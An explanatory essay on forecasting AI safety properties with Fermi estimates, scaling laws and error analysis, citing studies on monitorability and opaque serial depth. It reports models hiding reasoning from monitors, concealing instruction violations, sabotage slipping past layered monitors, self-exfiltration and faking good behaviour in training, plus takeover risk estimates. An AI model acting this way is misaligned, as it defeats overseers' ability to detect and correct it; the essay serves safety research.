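# Using Fermi estimates to forecast the safety properties of the next AI models

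## What is a Fermi estimate of a safety property?

A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation that combines a few guessed or looked-up quantities. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for getting usable answers from almost no data. Physicists and engineers use Fermi estimates to check longer calculations and to decide whether a longer calculation is worth doing.

AI safety researchers use the same kind of arithmetic to forecast properties of a company's next, stronger model, such as how often it will act against its instructions and how much of its reasoning people will be able to read. Some forecasts multiply three or four guesses together. Others fit a line to measurements of existing models and extend it a little. Fitting a line involves more statistics, but it still depends on a few assumptions that anyone can write down and challenge.

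### Fermi at Trinity

On 16 July 1945, the Manhattan Project set off the first nuclear explosion, at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Fermi watched from about ten miles away, as he describes in *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*. The blast reached him about 40 seconds after the flash, and he dropped small pieces of paper from about six feet before, during and after it passed. There was no wind, so he could measure how far the blast moved the falling pieces. They shifted about 2½ metres, from which he estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 10 kilotons of TNT.

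He left no working. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, tried to reconstruct it. Scraps of paper are light enough to move with the air, so the air itself must have moved 2.5 metres while the pressure pulse went by. Katz takes the pulse to have been about 500 metres thick, which means that at the speed of sound, 340 metres per second, it needed about a second and a half to pass. If the air started at its top speed and slowed steadily to rest, the top speed was

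2 × 2.5 m × 340 m/s ÷ 500 m = 3.4 m/s.

The next step is to calculate the energy in a half-shell of air 500 metres thick and 16 kilometres in radius, moving at that speed. After allowing for the compression of the air and the suction behind the pulse, the result is 1.5 kilotons. According to a formula in a 1944 Los Alamos report, only about 0.15 of a bomb's energy goes into the distant blast wave, so the total is 1.5 divided by 0.15, or 10 kilotons. Only the 2.5 metres came from the scraps of paper. Everything else had to come from theory or judgement, and Katz can show only that Fermi could have made the estimate this way.

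Fermi's estimate was too low by a factor of about two. The US government's long-standing figure is 21 kilotons. In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) estimated 24.8 ± 2 kilotons from thirteen samples of trinitite, the glass that the fireball made from desert sand. Part of the gap exists because some of the energy left as radiation and never pushed any air, so Katz treats Fermi's number as a lower bound. The estimate was still accurate enough to answer that morning's question of whether the bomb had worked.

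That is roughly the accuracy to expect, since a good Fermi estimate lands within a factor of two or three, or within a factor of ten when the inputs are poor. A more elaborate calculation is not always more accurate. Katz points out that an early numerical calculation, run on IBM equipment, would have put the blast's share of the energy at 0.016 instead of 0.15, and so the yield at an impossible 90 kilotons. Errors also matter more in some inputs than in others. The official history of Los Alamos gives the shift of the paper as 2½ feet instead of 2½ metres. In Katz's reconstruction the energy is proportional to the square of the shift, so that error alone would reduce the estimate from 10 kilotons to less than one.

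Errors can also offset each other. In *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026) found that two older studies of trinitite had used a value about nine times too high for the caesium-137 that fission makes directly, and had assumed the debris was spread over an area about eleven times too large. These mistakes pushed the yield in opposite directions, so correcting both hardly changed the results. But the offset did not make either result right. The two studies had used the same method and reported 13 and 40 kilotons.

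### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what people can see

A safety property is a measurable feature of a model that bears on whether people can use it safely. A forecaster needs a specific claim, such as "the model fails in 2% of these test runs", because "safe" on its own is too vague to forecast.

Some safety properties are capabilities, meaning what a model can do when it tries. One example is a model's score on a test of virology knowledge, which could help someone make a weapon. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, gives Virology Capabilities Test scores of 22.0% for human experts and 25.7% for Qwen3-Coder, a comparison model. The model's score has a margin of ±8.0 points, so the test does not show that the model beats the experts.

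Propensities are what a model tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain why the two need different mathematics. For a capability, the standard model of test-taking gives the chance of success as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. At θ = b the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. Propensities can go wrong in both directions. Offer a choice between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15; a timid agent takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two S-curves, one rising and one falling, to get a hill with an ideal band in the middle.

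One propensity that developers already measure is how often a model seriously misbehaves on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The remaining safety properties concern how well people can see what the model is doing and how much work it takes them to correct it. Much of what they can see depends on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from that text and from the model's actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score two components of monitorability. Legibility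 is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The work of correction can also be measured, for instance by the number of training examples needed to bring a bad habit below a fixed rate.

The change from Sol to Astra is a good reason to forecast safety properties separately, because they did not move together. Astra's skill at cyberattacks rose to the level that OpenAI's own rules class as Critical, while flags for serious misbehaviour halved. Monitorability got worse: OpenAI found Astra better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to write incriminating things in it. Forkast, a news site, reports that this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. A single forecast of "safety" could not have captured these changes. The properties also affect one another. Misbehaviour has to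 be noticed before it can be flagged, so a fall in monitorability makes a fall in flags a little harder to trust, though OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade.

Propensities look like the hardest of these to forecast. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of what models would do if given dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes unsafe propensities as emerging unpredictably as models scale. If that were always true, there would be little point in trying to forecast them, but there is some evidence of regularity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated propensities on one benchmark and successfully predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. However, they predicted across tasks for the same models, which is easier than predicting from one model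 to its successor.

### Generations, proxies and power laws

A model generation is one step in a developer's series of released models, such as the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The new model usually has more compute and a changed training recipe. The changed recipe makes forecasting harder. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the make-up of its pre-training data to the grading of its answers in reinforcement learning, and no measure of size would have captured those changes.

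Forecasters still need a variable for the horizontal axis. They use a capability proxy, a quantity that stands for a model's scale or ability. It can be the model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside it, 27 billion in the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models), its training compute (for example, 10^24 arithmetic operations), its score on an index of benchmarks, or its release date.

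The simplest link between a proxy N and a safety property y is a power law,

y = aN^b,

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The power b is the scaling exponent, and a tenfold rise in N multiplies y by 10^b. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with 1 billion parameters misbehaves in 1% of test runs and one with 10 billion in 2%. Then b is about 0.3, since 10^0.3 is about 2, and the law predicts 4% at 100 billion. An exponent of −0.3 would halve the rate at each tenfold step instead. Rates have a ceiling, however. Start the same law at 40% and it gives 80% and then 160%, so a forecaster working near the top of the range needs a curve that flattens.

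Many safety properties depend on how well a detector works, which is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, ten harmful requests and ten harmless ones make 100 pairs, and if the detector gives the harmful request the higher score in 90 of them, its AUROC is 0.90. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading models' reasoning as a safety measure, cautions that a monitor's accuracy is not enough to tell whether it will prevent harm, partly because the model may be trying to evade it.

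### Extrapolation and first principles

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distinguishes two ways to forecast AI capabilities. One is to extrapolate the trend in past measurements. The other is to ignore the trend and reason from first principles about what a task demands and what resources are available.

Erdil makes a first-principles Fermi estimate of how much training compute should be enough to match a human. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, and the brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 10^24 operations should be enough, given a good enough algorithm. The largest models had passed that mark about two years before he wrote and still fell short of people in many domains, so he concludes that the algorithms were lagging. The calculation estimates the compute but not how good the algorithms are, and first-principles estimates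 commonly leave a factor unknown in this way.

Erdil's example of extrapolation going wrong is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of how much AI would add to economic output over ten years. In that estimate, about 20% of tasks were exposed to language models and about 23% of those would be worth automating, or 4.6% of all tasks. A 15% cost saving on each of these tasks is a productivity gain of about 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's published 0.7%. Erdil accepts the multiplication but objects that the 20% covers only what language models could do at the time, and that later systems would do many other things. He thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that models already manage at some minimal level, but that reasoning from first principles is much better for tasks they cannot do at all.

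This applies fairly directly to safety properties. A forecaster can extend the trend if a misbehaviour appears in 1% of a small model's runs and 2% of a larger one's, but has no trend to extend if nobody has yet seen the misbehaviour and every measured rate is zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related caution, added six days after release, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

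Some safety properties that can't be estimated from a trend can be estimated from a model's architecture. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses the architecture alone to calculate an upper limit on how long a computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. An estimate can also start from the amount of training data. If a developer trains on ten times as much text but keeps the same set of safety examples, their share of the training data falls to about a tenth of what it was. Neither figure is enough to predict behaviour, because the upper limit doesn't show how much hidden reasoning the model actually does, and a further assumption is needed to get from a share of the data to a rate of failure.

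Extrapolation has the opposite weakness, because it starts from real behaviour but assumes that the next model will be the same kind of model as the last. Some researchers have proposed models that reason in numbers instead of words, which, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, would limit what people can see of their thinking. We couldn't predict how monitorable such a model would be from a trend among models that reason in text.

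### Why the number has to come first

Developers can train the next model and measure its safety properties, and they do. That measurement is better than any forecast, but it can come too late. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that unexpected propensities and capabilities often come to light only after developers have built and deployed a system. Even without a legal duty to look ahead, some decisions have to be made before there is anything to measure.

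Safeguards and monitors take time to build. Astra was already in development when OpenAI determined that the model might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. The company tightened its security controls, monitored all of the model's tool use, and paused any work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. An earlier forecast, even one accurate only to within a factor of a few, might have given OpenAI more time to prepare.

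The lead time a developer needs depends on how steeply risk rises as models become more capable. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives rough guesses for AI systems whose developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. It estimates a danger equivalent to a 0.25% chance of AI takeover for systems that triple the pace of AI research, 5% for systems that speed it up tenfold, and 25% for systems just able to automate it entirely. The essay describes these numbers as very uncertain, and they aren't based on measurements. If they are right, though, risk rises twentyfold between the first stage and the second, and safeguards designed for the current model would be far too weak for its successor.

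Architecture is the hardest choice to reverse, because a developer makes it before training begins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs, in which a model passes its internal state forward from step to step, because such designs allow long reasoning that never appears in the chain of thought. If the finished model's reasoning turns out to be unreadable, changing the design means paying for the training run again.

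## How do you build an estimate for the next model, and how wide is its error?

A forecast of a safety property usually takes six steps. The forecaster defines the property and its test, splits the property into factors, chooses a capability proxy, estimates how much the proxy will grow by the next generation, applies a scaling exponent, and gives the answer as a range. In an invented example, a developer wants to know how often its next coding agent will break an explicit instruction and then leave that out of its report to the user.

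### From a property to a number

The test has to stay the same from model to model, because otherwise a change in the results could come from the test rather than the model. Here the test is 1,000 coding tasks, with the same prompts, tools and grading rules each time. The current agent breaks an instruction on 40 tasks and fails to report it on 10 of those, so the rate of unreported violations is 1% of all tasks.

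That 1% is the product of two factors: the agent breaks an instruction on 4% of tasks, and it fails to report 25% of those violations. Splitting a property this way is useful when the factors change at different speeds, or when the forecaster has better evidence about the factors than about the whole. The second factor has to be the share of violations that go unreported, since the agent's general reporting rate could be quite different.

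The developer uses training compute as the proxy and plans to give the next model ten times as much. Suppose its earlier models show that a tenfold rise in compute multiplies the violation rate by 0.63, an exponent of −0.2. The estimated violation rate then falls from 4% to 2.5%. An exponent fitted to much smaller models may be biased, so the recent models matter most.

The 25% rate needs different treatment, because a power law can push a large rate past 100%. The usual remedy is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. The odds of a rate p are p/(1 − p), so a rate of 25% has odds of 1/3. Any log-odds value converts back to a rate between 0 and 100%, so the line never predicts an impossible rate. For small rates, the odds almost equal the rate, so the line is practically the same as a power law. The predicted rate levels off as it approaches 100%. Doubling the odds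 of a 40% rate twice, for example, gives 57% and then 73%.

Suppose each tenfold rise in compute has doubled the odds of silence. Odds of 1/3 become 2/3, a rate of 40%. Multiplying 2.5% by 40% gives 1.0%, the same as today. Someone who extrapolated only the total would have forecast no change and missed that the next agent is likely to break fewer instructions but hide a larger share of its violations.

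The last step is to calculate the range. Ten unreported violations in 1,000 runs is a small count, so with sampling error alone, the current rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The exponents add more uncertainty.

### Testing a split on robot planners

A forecaster can check a split by measuring the factors and the whole separately. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, did this for language models that write plans for robots. In one of their examples, a person asks a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while shutting it in a drawer is safe. The model has to work out from the situation which actions are dangerous.

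The researchers wrote a program that checks plans against fixed rules, and they ran 23 models on 1,044 difficult tasks. They measured three rates:

- Feasibility (F) is the share of plans that reach the goal.
- Safety (S) is the share that reach the goal without triggering a danger.
- Safety intention (SI) is the share that avoid the danger, whether or not the plan would work. To measure it, the program grants every action the conditions it needs and then looks for harm.

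Their proposed split is S ≈ F × SI. A straight line through the 23 models, with measured safety on one axis and the product on the other, has a slope of 1.035 and accounts for 99% of the variation. The individual models are less impressive:

| Model | F | SI | F × SI | Measured S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 high | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.5% | 56.3% |
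| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 27.3% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.7% | 55.7% | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Think | 22.5% | 49.8% | 11.2% | 3.2% |

The agreement at the top of the table is almost automatic, because when nearly every plan works, S and SI count nearly the same plans. Further down, the product is too high, by a factor of 3.5 for the last model. The product would be exact if its second factor were the share of *working* plans that are safe. For Qwen3-Next-80B-Think that share is 14.0%, far below its SI of 49.8%. One possible reason is that the safe plan typically needs one more action than the dangerous one, so a weak planner is more likely to get the safe plan wrong.

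Even so, the split changes the forecast. Among the 18 open-source models, which range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Safety rose by 12.0 points, 0.45 times as fast (95% interval 0.34 to 0.55), and safety intention rose by only 4.5 points. Most of the gain in safety therefore came from better planning, which can't add more once feasibility reaches 100%. After that, only the 4.5-point growth in safety intention remains, so extending the 12-point trend would overestimate safety.

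These slopes also show why percentage points are a poor unit for extrapolation. Llama-3.1-405B starts at a feasibility of 52.5%. Adding 26.8 points gives 79.3% for a model ten times larger and an impossible 106.1% for one a hundred times larger. In odds, the rise from 25.7% to 52.5% is a multiplication by 3.2. Repeating it gives nearly the same result for the model ten times larger, 78%, and 92% for the one a hundred times larger.

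Parameter count was a weak proxy here. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp went from 51.4% to 99.3% feasibility when it reasoned before answering, with no change in size. Three proprietary reasoning models reached 71–81% safety intention, while every open-source model scored between 38% and 57%. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, on the size trend alone, an open model would need around 200,000 trillion parameters to match the best of the three, more than 100,000 times as many as the largest current models have. Such an implausible result is useful because it suggests that the better models improved through something parameter count doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues think it was the training method, though the companies publish too little about their training to confirm it.

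### How fast is the proxy growing?

The developer in the invented example knows how much compute it plans to use. An outsider usually has to estimate it by extending a past trend, and the result depends on the starting point chosen for that trend.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) finds that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 196.5 days if the trend is fitted from 2019, and every 88.6 days if it is fitted from 2024. Growth over a year is 2 raised to the power of 365 divided by the doubling time, which is 3.6× for the trend from 2019 and 17× for the trend from 2024. Starting in 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, or growth of about 7× a year.

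Either window can be defended. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can't keep growing so quickly. That favours the longer window. But Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative a month after she made them.

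Some of the acceleration comes from METR replacing and adding tasks in its test. On the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about 10× a year. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the others. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that fixing a mistake METR later found in its statistical method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That is about a month of growth at the fast rate, which is small compared with the difference between the windows. In another post, METR (2026), one of the main researchers on the original study warned that many readers overstate how precise these measurements are.

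The choice of window affects a safety forecast more when the exponent relating the safety property to the horizon is larger. Suppose the next generation is six months away. The horizon grows 1.9× on the slow trend and 4.2× on the fast one. If the exponent is 0.3, the safety property changes by 1.2× or 1.5×, and the choice of window hardly matters. The choice would matter a great deal with an exponent of 1, because the property would then change by the full 1.9× or 4.2×.

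You also have to choose the shape of the curve, and the data often don't show which shape is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of curve to METR's results, including one that levels off and two that accelerate. All four fitted the past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, shows how far a curve can drive a result. One curve in its original timelines model started with 15-minute tasks and a first doubling that took 4.5 months. (It used the tasks that models complete 80% of the time instead of half the time.) Each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for endlessly many doublings is

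4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years. The starting horizon of 15 minutes isn't part of the sum, so a model that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach infinity on the same date. The forecasters switched to another method before then, when the horizon reached a threshold they had chosen. But the curve rises so steeply that it passes very different thresholds at nearly the same time. One forecaster chose a month and a half of work and the other chose ten years, about 80 times longer, yet the curve passes the second threshold only about eight months after the first. The model's further assumption that AI speeds up AI research makes that gap even shorter.

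Early data would hardly have exposed the problem. After one year this curve gives 7.7× growth and a steady doubling every 4.5 months gives 6.3×, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements of individual models, which is a factor of about two. After three years the curves give roughly 40,000× and 256×. The 10% was among the most influential numbers in the model, yet the original version gave it no range, though a later one did. The wrong curve may do little harm to a forecast for the next generation, but a forecast several generations ahead should use more than one curve and report how far apart the answers are.

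### How errors multiply

Suppose a forecaster multiplies four factors and knows each one to within 3×, meaning that the true value probably lies between a third of the guess and three times the guess. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so each factor contributes an error of up to log 3. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they partly cancel. Statisticians combine independent errors by adding their squares and taking the square root:

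√(4 × (log 3)²) = 2 log 3 = log 9.

The product is therefore accurate to within about 9×. If all four errors move together, none of them cancel, and the total error is 4 log 3 = log 81, or 81×. An estimate of 1% would then run from about 0.01% to 81%, which is too wide to be a useful forecast. A correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors gives about 32×.

People also tend to be less accurate than they think. In the comments on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who does some work with METR recalled hearing that only about 60% of the estimates of how long people would take on some of METR's tasks were within 3× of the measured times. This is second-hand, but if it is typical, a "within 3×" range contains the true value only about 60% of the time, rather than the 90% or 95% that readers may assume.

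An attempt to estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States, in the essay *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, shows how errors can share a direction. Its author assumed that 300 million people each buy a car every five years, that each purchase takes two hours of a salesperson's time, and that a dealership has ten salespeople who each spend 2,000 hours a year selling:

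300 million ÷ 5 × 2 ÷ (10 × 2,000) = 6,000 dealerships.

The essay gives the true figure as 60,000. By the rule for independent errors, five factors that are each off by 2× should give an error of less than 5×. But purchases probably take longer than two hours, dealerships probably have fewer than ten salespeople, and the salespeople aren't always busy. Correcting any of these raises the answer. The author had never bought a car or lived in the United States, and this gap in knowledge may have affected several guesses at once. In AI forecasts, a new training method could similarly shift every factor in the product together.

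An error in the exponent matters more the further the forecast extrapolates in compute. If an exponent is uncertain by 0.15, the forecast is uncertain by 10^0.15, or 1.4×, after a tenfold increase in compute, and by 2.8× after a thousandfold increase. In the coding-agent example, the small count makes the current rate uncertain by about 2×, and the two exponents each contribute a further factor of roughly 1.4. If these errors are independent, they combine to 2.3×, so the forecast is 1.0%, with a range from 0.4% to 2.3%. If they all go the same way, the range is 0.25% to 4%. Neither range allows for the chance that a new training recipe breaks the trend.

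### Why single numbers mislead

A product of best guesses can be badly misleading even when every guess is reasonable. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed this in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), which is about why we see no other civilisations in a galaxy of more than 100 billion stars. In their simplified example, nine things have to happen for a civilisation to appear around a star, and the probability of each could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine midpoints of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star. With 100 billion stars, we should then expect 100 civilisations, which would make an empty galaxy seem practically impossible.

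If we repeatedly draw the nine probabilities at random from their ranges, the average is still 100 civilisations, but about one galaxy in five has none. A few draws with enormous numbers of civilisations keep the average high. A forecast of 100 serious AI failures a year could be the average of a similar spread, with a fair chance of none and a small chance of thousands. To show that spread, a forecaster can draw each factor at random from its range, multiply them, repeat this a few thousand times, and report the full range of results and how often each occurs.

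A single number also hides which input matters most, as happened with a well-known forecast of human-level AI. Cotra's report on "biological anchors" (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how quickly developers would reach that amount. It put the likely date in the 2050s. In a review of what went wrong, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) thinks Cotra was close on how spending would grow and how fast the price of computation would fall. But she expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation 30% more effective every year, and he puts the real figure at about 200%.

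An error like this compounds. Over a decade, algorithms become about 14 times more efficient if they improve by 30% a year, and about 59,000 times more efficient if they improve by 200%. Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had expected the effective computation for training, which also includes spending and hardware, to grow 3.6× a year, but the retrospective puts the growth at 10.7×. Alexander describes the distance to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, that takes 22 years at the slower rate, until about 2042, and 12 years at the faster one, until about 2032. Davidson's version of the full model shifts similarly, from a median of 2043 to 2030 with the corrected numbers.

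Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least. She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress in her model, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system nobody has built. Readers could change her inputs, yet the model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom Alexander quotes, had criticised the model for using single values for core variables such as algorithmic efficiency, where ranges would have made its forecast less certain.

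Other critics reject more than one input. Cotra estimated that AI algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, a reader objected that these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contained little information about AI in 2020. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* goes further and argues that averaging several guesses doesn't help if the process that produced them is disconnected from the subject. One of Cotra's anchors was all the computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution, over 90% of which came from nematode worms.

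It's hard to say how fully the successful correction answers this criticism. Changing a couple of inputs brought the model close to present expectations, which suggests its structure was sound. But those expectations are themselves forecasts, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an observed date would be. It is clearer that a forecaster should vary each input across its plausible range, see which one changes the answer most, and do most of the research on that one.

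### Do people estimate better in pieces?

Psychologists call splitting an estimate into factors "decomposition", and experiments have tested whether it helps. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students questions with known answers, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Half the students answered directly. The others answered a series of smaller questions on topics such as population, family size and the number of families that owned a camera, and the researchers multiplied their answers.

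The researchers scored each answer by how many times too high or too low it was, so that a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 5 means an error of five times in either direction. They ran the test on three groups, two of which answered all five questions. These are the ranges of the groups' median scores:

| Question | Direct answer | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| US families | 1.3–1.4 | 1.2–1.3 |
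| High-school dropouts | 5.3–5.9 | 2.2–6.0 |
| Polaroid film | 5.1–21 | 2.1–7.0 |
| Tobacco production | 9–103 | 2.1–7.4 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 351–831 | 148–185 |

Breaking a question into smaller ones gave significantly more accurate estimates in 9 of the 13 comparisons and slightly less accurate estimates in one. It was especially good at preventing huge errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers built from smaller questions. But the estimates could still be too inaccurate to use. One question asked how many postcards a contest had received, and the correct answer was 66.5 million. Even with that question broken up, the typical student was wrong by a factor of more than 100.

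MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) narrowed the finding in *Judgmental Decomposition*. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition had helped on nine problems where the answer was extreme and very uncertain, but not on six where it wasn't. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten new problems, and decomposition again improved accuracy on the extreme and uncertain ones. A later review, *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), lists 17 comparisons of decomposition with other approaches and reports that it reduced error by an average of 35% in the nine that measured the size of the change. MacGregor's chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* adds that multiplying factors is especially sensitive to correlated errors, as the arithmetic above suggests.

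These results give qualified support to splitting up safety forecasts. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses is an extreme and unfamiliar quantity, like the number of postcards, so breaking it up should help. A failure rate of 20% on a standard test is neither, and direct extrapolation might do just as well. The students were also estimating facts that already existed, using factors someone else had chosen, whereas a safety forecaster has to choose the factors as well as estimate them. In a small side test by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students who broke up two problems themselves did worse on both than 11 students who received a ready-made version, although the groups were too small for the difference to be significant.

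### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some forecasters multiply probabilities instead of quantities. They list the stages an event has to pass through and give each one a probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called a common misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argued that you can make almost any event look unlikely by listing enough stages, because people are reluctant to give any single stage a probability close to 100%.

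His best-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump about a 50% chance of getting through each of six stages to the Republican nomination. Multiplying those chances gives about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so Silver should have used higher probabilities for the later stages. At 80% per stage the result is 26%, and at 90% it is 53%. A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same result.

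The reply is that these are mistakes in using the method, which a careful forecaster can avoid. Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier stages have happened and the forecaster adds up the separate routes. Listing many routes can make an estimate too high. Someone who lists six independent ways for a disaster to happen and gives each only a 10% chance arrives at a 47% chance of disaster. Failing to condition on earlier stages can also make the product too large. This happened in the robot-planning study because the working plans of weak planners were less safe than their plans in general.

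In safety forecasts, conditioning each stage on the earlier ones often changes the answer more than any single guess does. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in 1% of tasks, an automated monitor misses 10% of the attempts, and a human reviewer misses 10%. Multiplying these gives one undetected case in 10,000 tasks. But an attempt subtle enough to get past the monitor is probably subtle enough to get past the reviewer too. If the reviewer misses 80% of the attempts that the monitor missed, the rate is eight in 10,000. You can measure the reviewer's miss rate on these attempts by showing the reviewer only cases that the monitor has already missed.

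## What can be worked out from the architecture before a model is trained?

The coding-agent forecast needed measurements of earlier models. A developer can estimate one safety property without such measurements, because a model's architecture limits how much step-by-step reasoning it can do before it has to write something down.

### Why long reasoning has to appear in the text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces each new token in one pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, called activations, and passes its results up to the next layer. It can also use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. Information gets from a high layer back to a low one only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the input to the next pass.

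A single pass can therefore do a lot of work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 such steps and one pass can do 50 (both numbers are invented). The model then needs at least 20 passes, and must write its intermediate results as text to carry them from one pass to the next.

Complexity theorists study the same limit in circuits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, there are problems that an ordinary program can solve quickly but no shallow circuit can solve. One of them is planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much of this kind of planning in a single pass.

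This is useful for safety because many of the worst things a model might do take planning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. One is a model that secretly runs copies of itself inside the company that made it, and the other is a model that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. They accept that some harmful acts need little reasoning, and the architecture gives no protection against those.

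### Counting the steps

To give opaque serial depth (the longest computation between readable steps) an exact definition, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the model as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate does one operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a fixed function to one number. They mark some points in the circuit as readable, usually the tokens, and look for the longest path that runs from one readable point to another without touching a third. In symbols,

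opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of Depth(f_u),

where f_u is the function that computes u from the readable points before it, and Depth(f_u) is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes f_u. The size limit rules out a trick. A gigantic table of every possible input and its output could stand in for a model that reasons at great length, and the table would make that model look shallow.

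Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably impossible in practice, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own operations form such a circuit. The only complication is that a gate can add just two numbers at a time. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so adding a thousand numbers takes ten.

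Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
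| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
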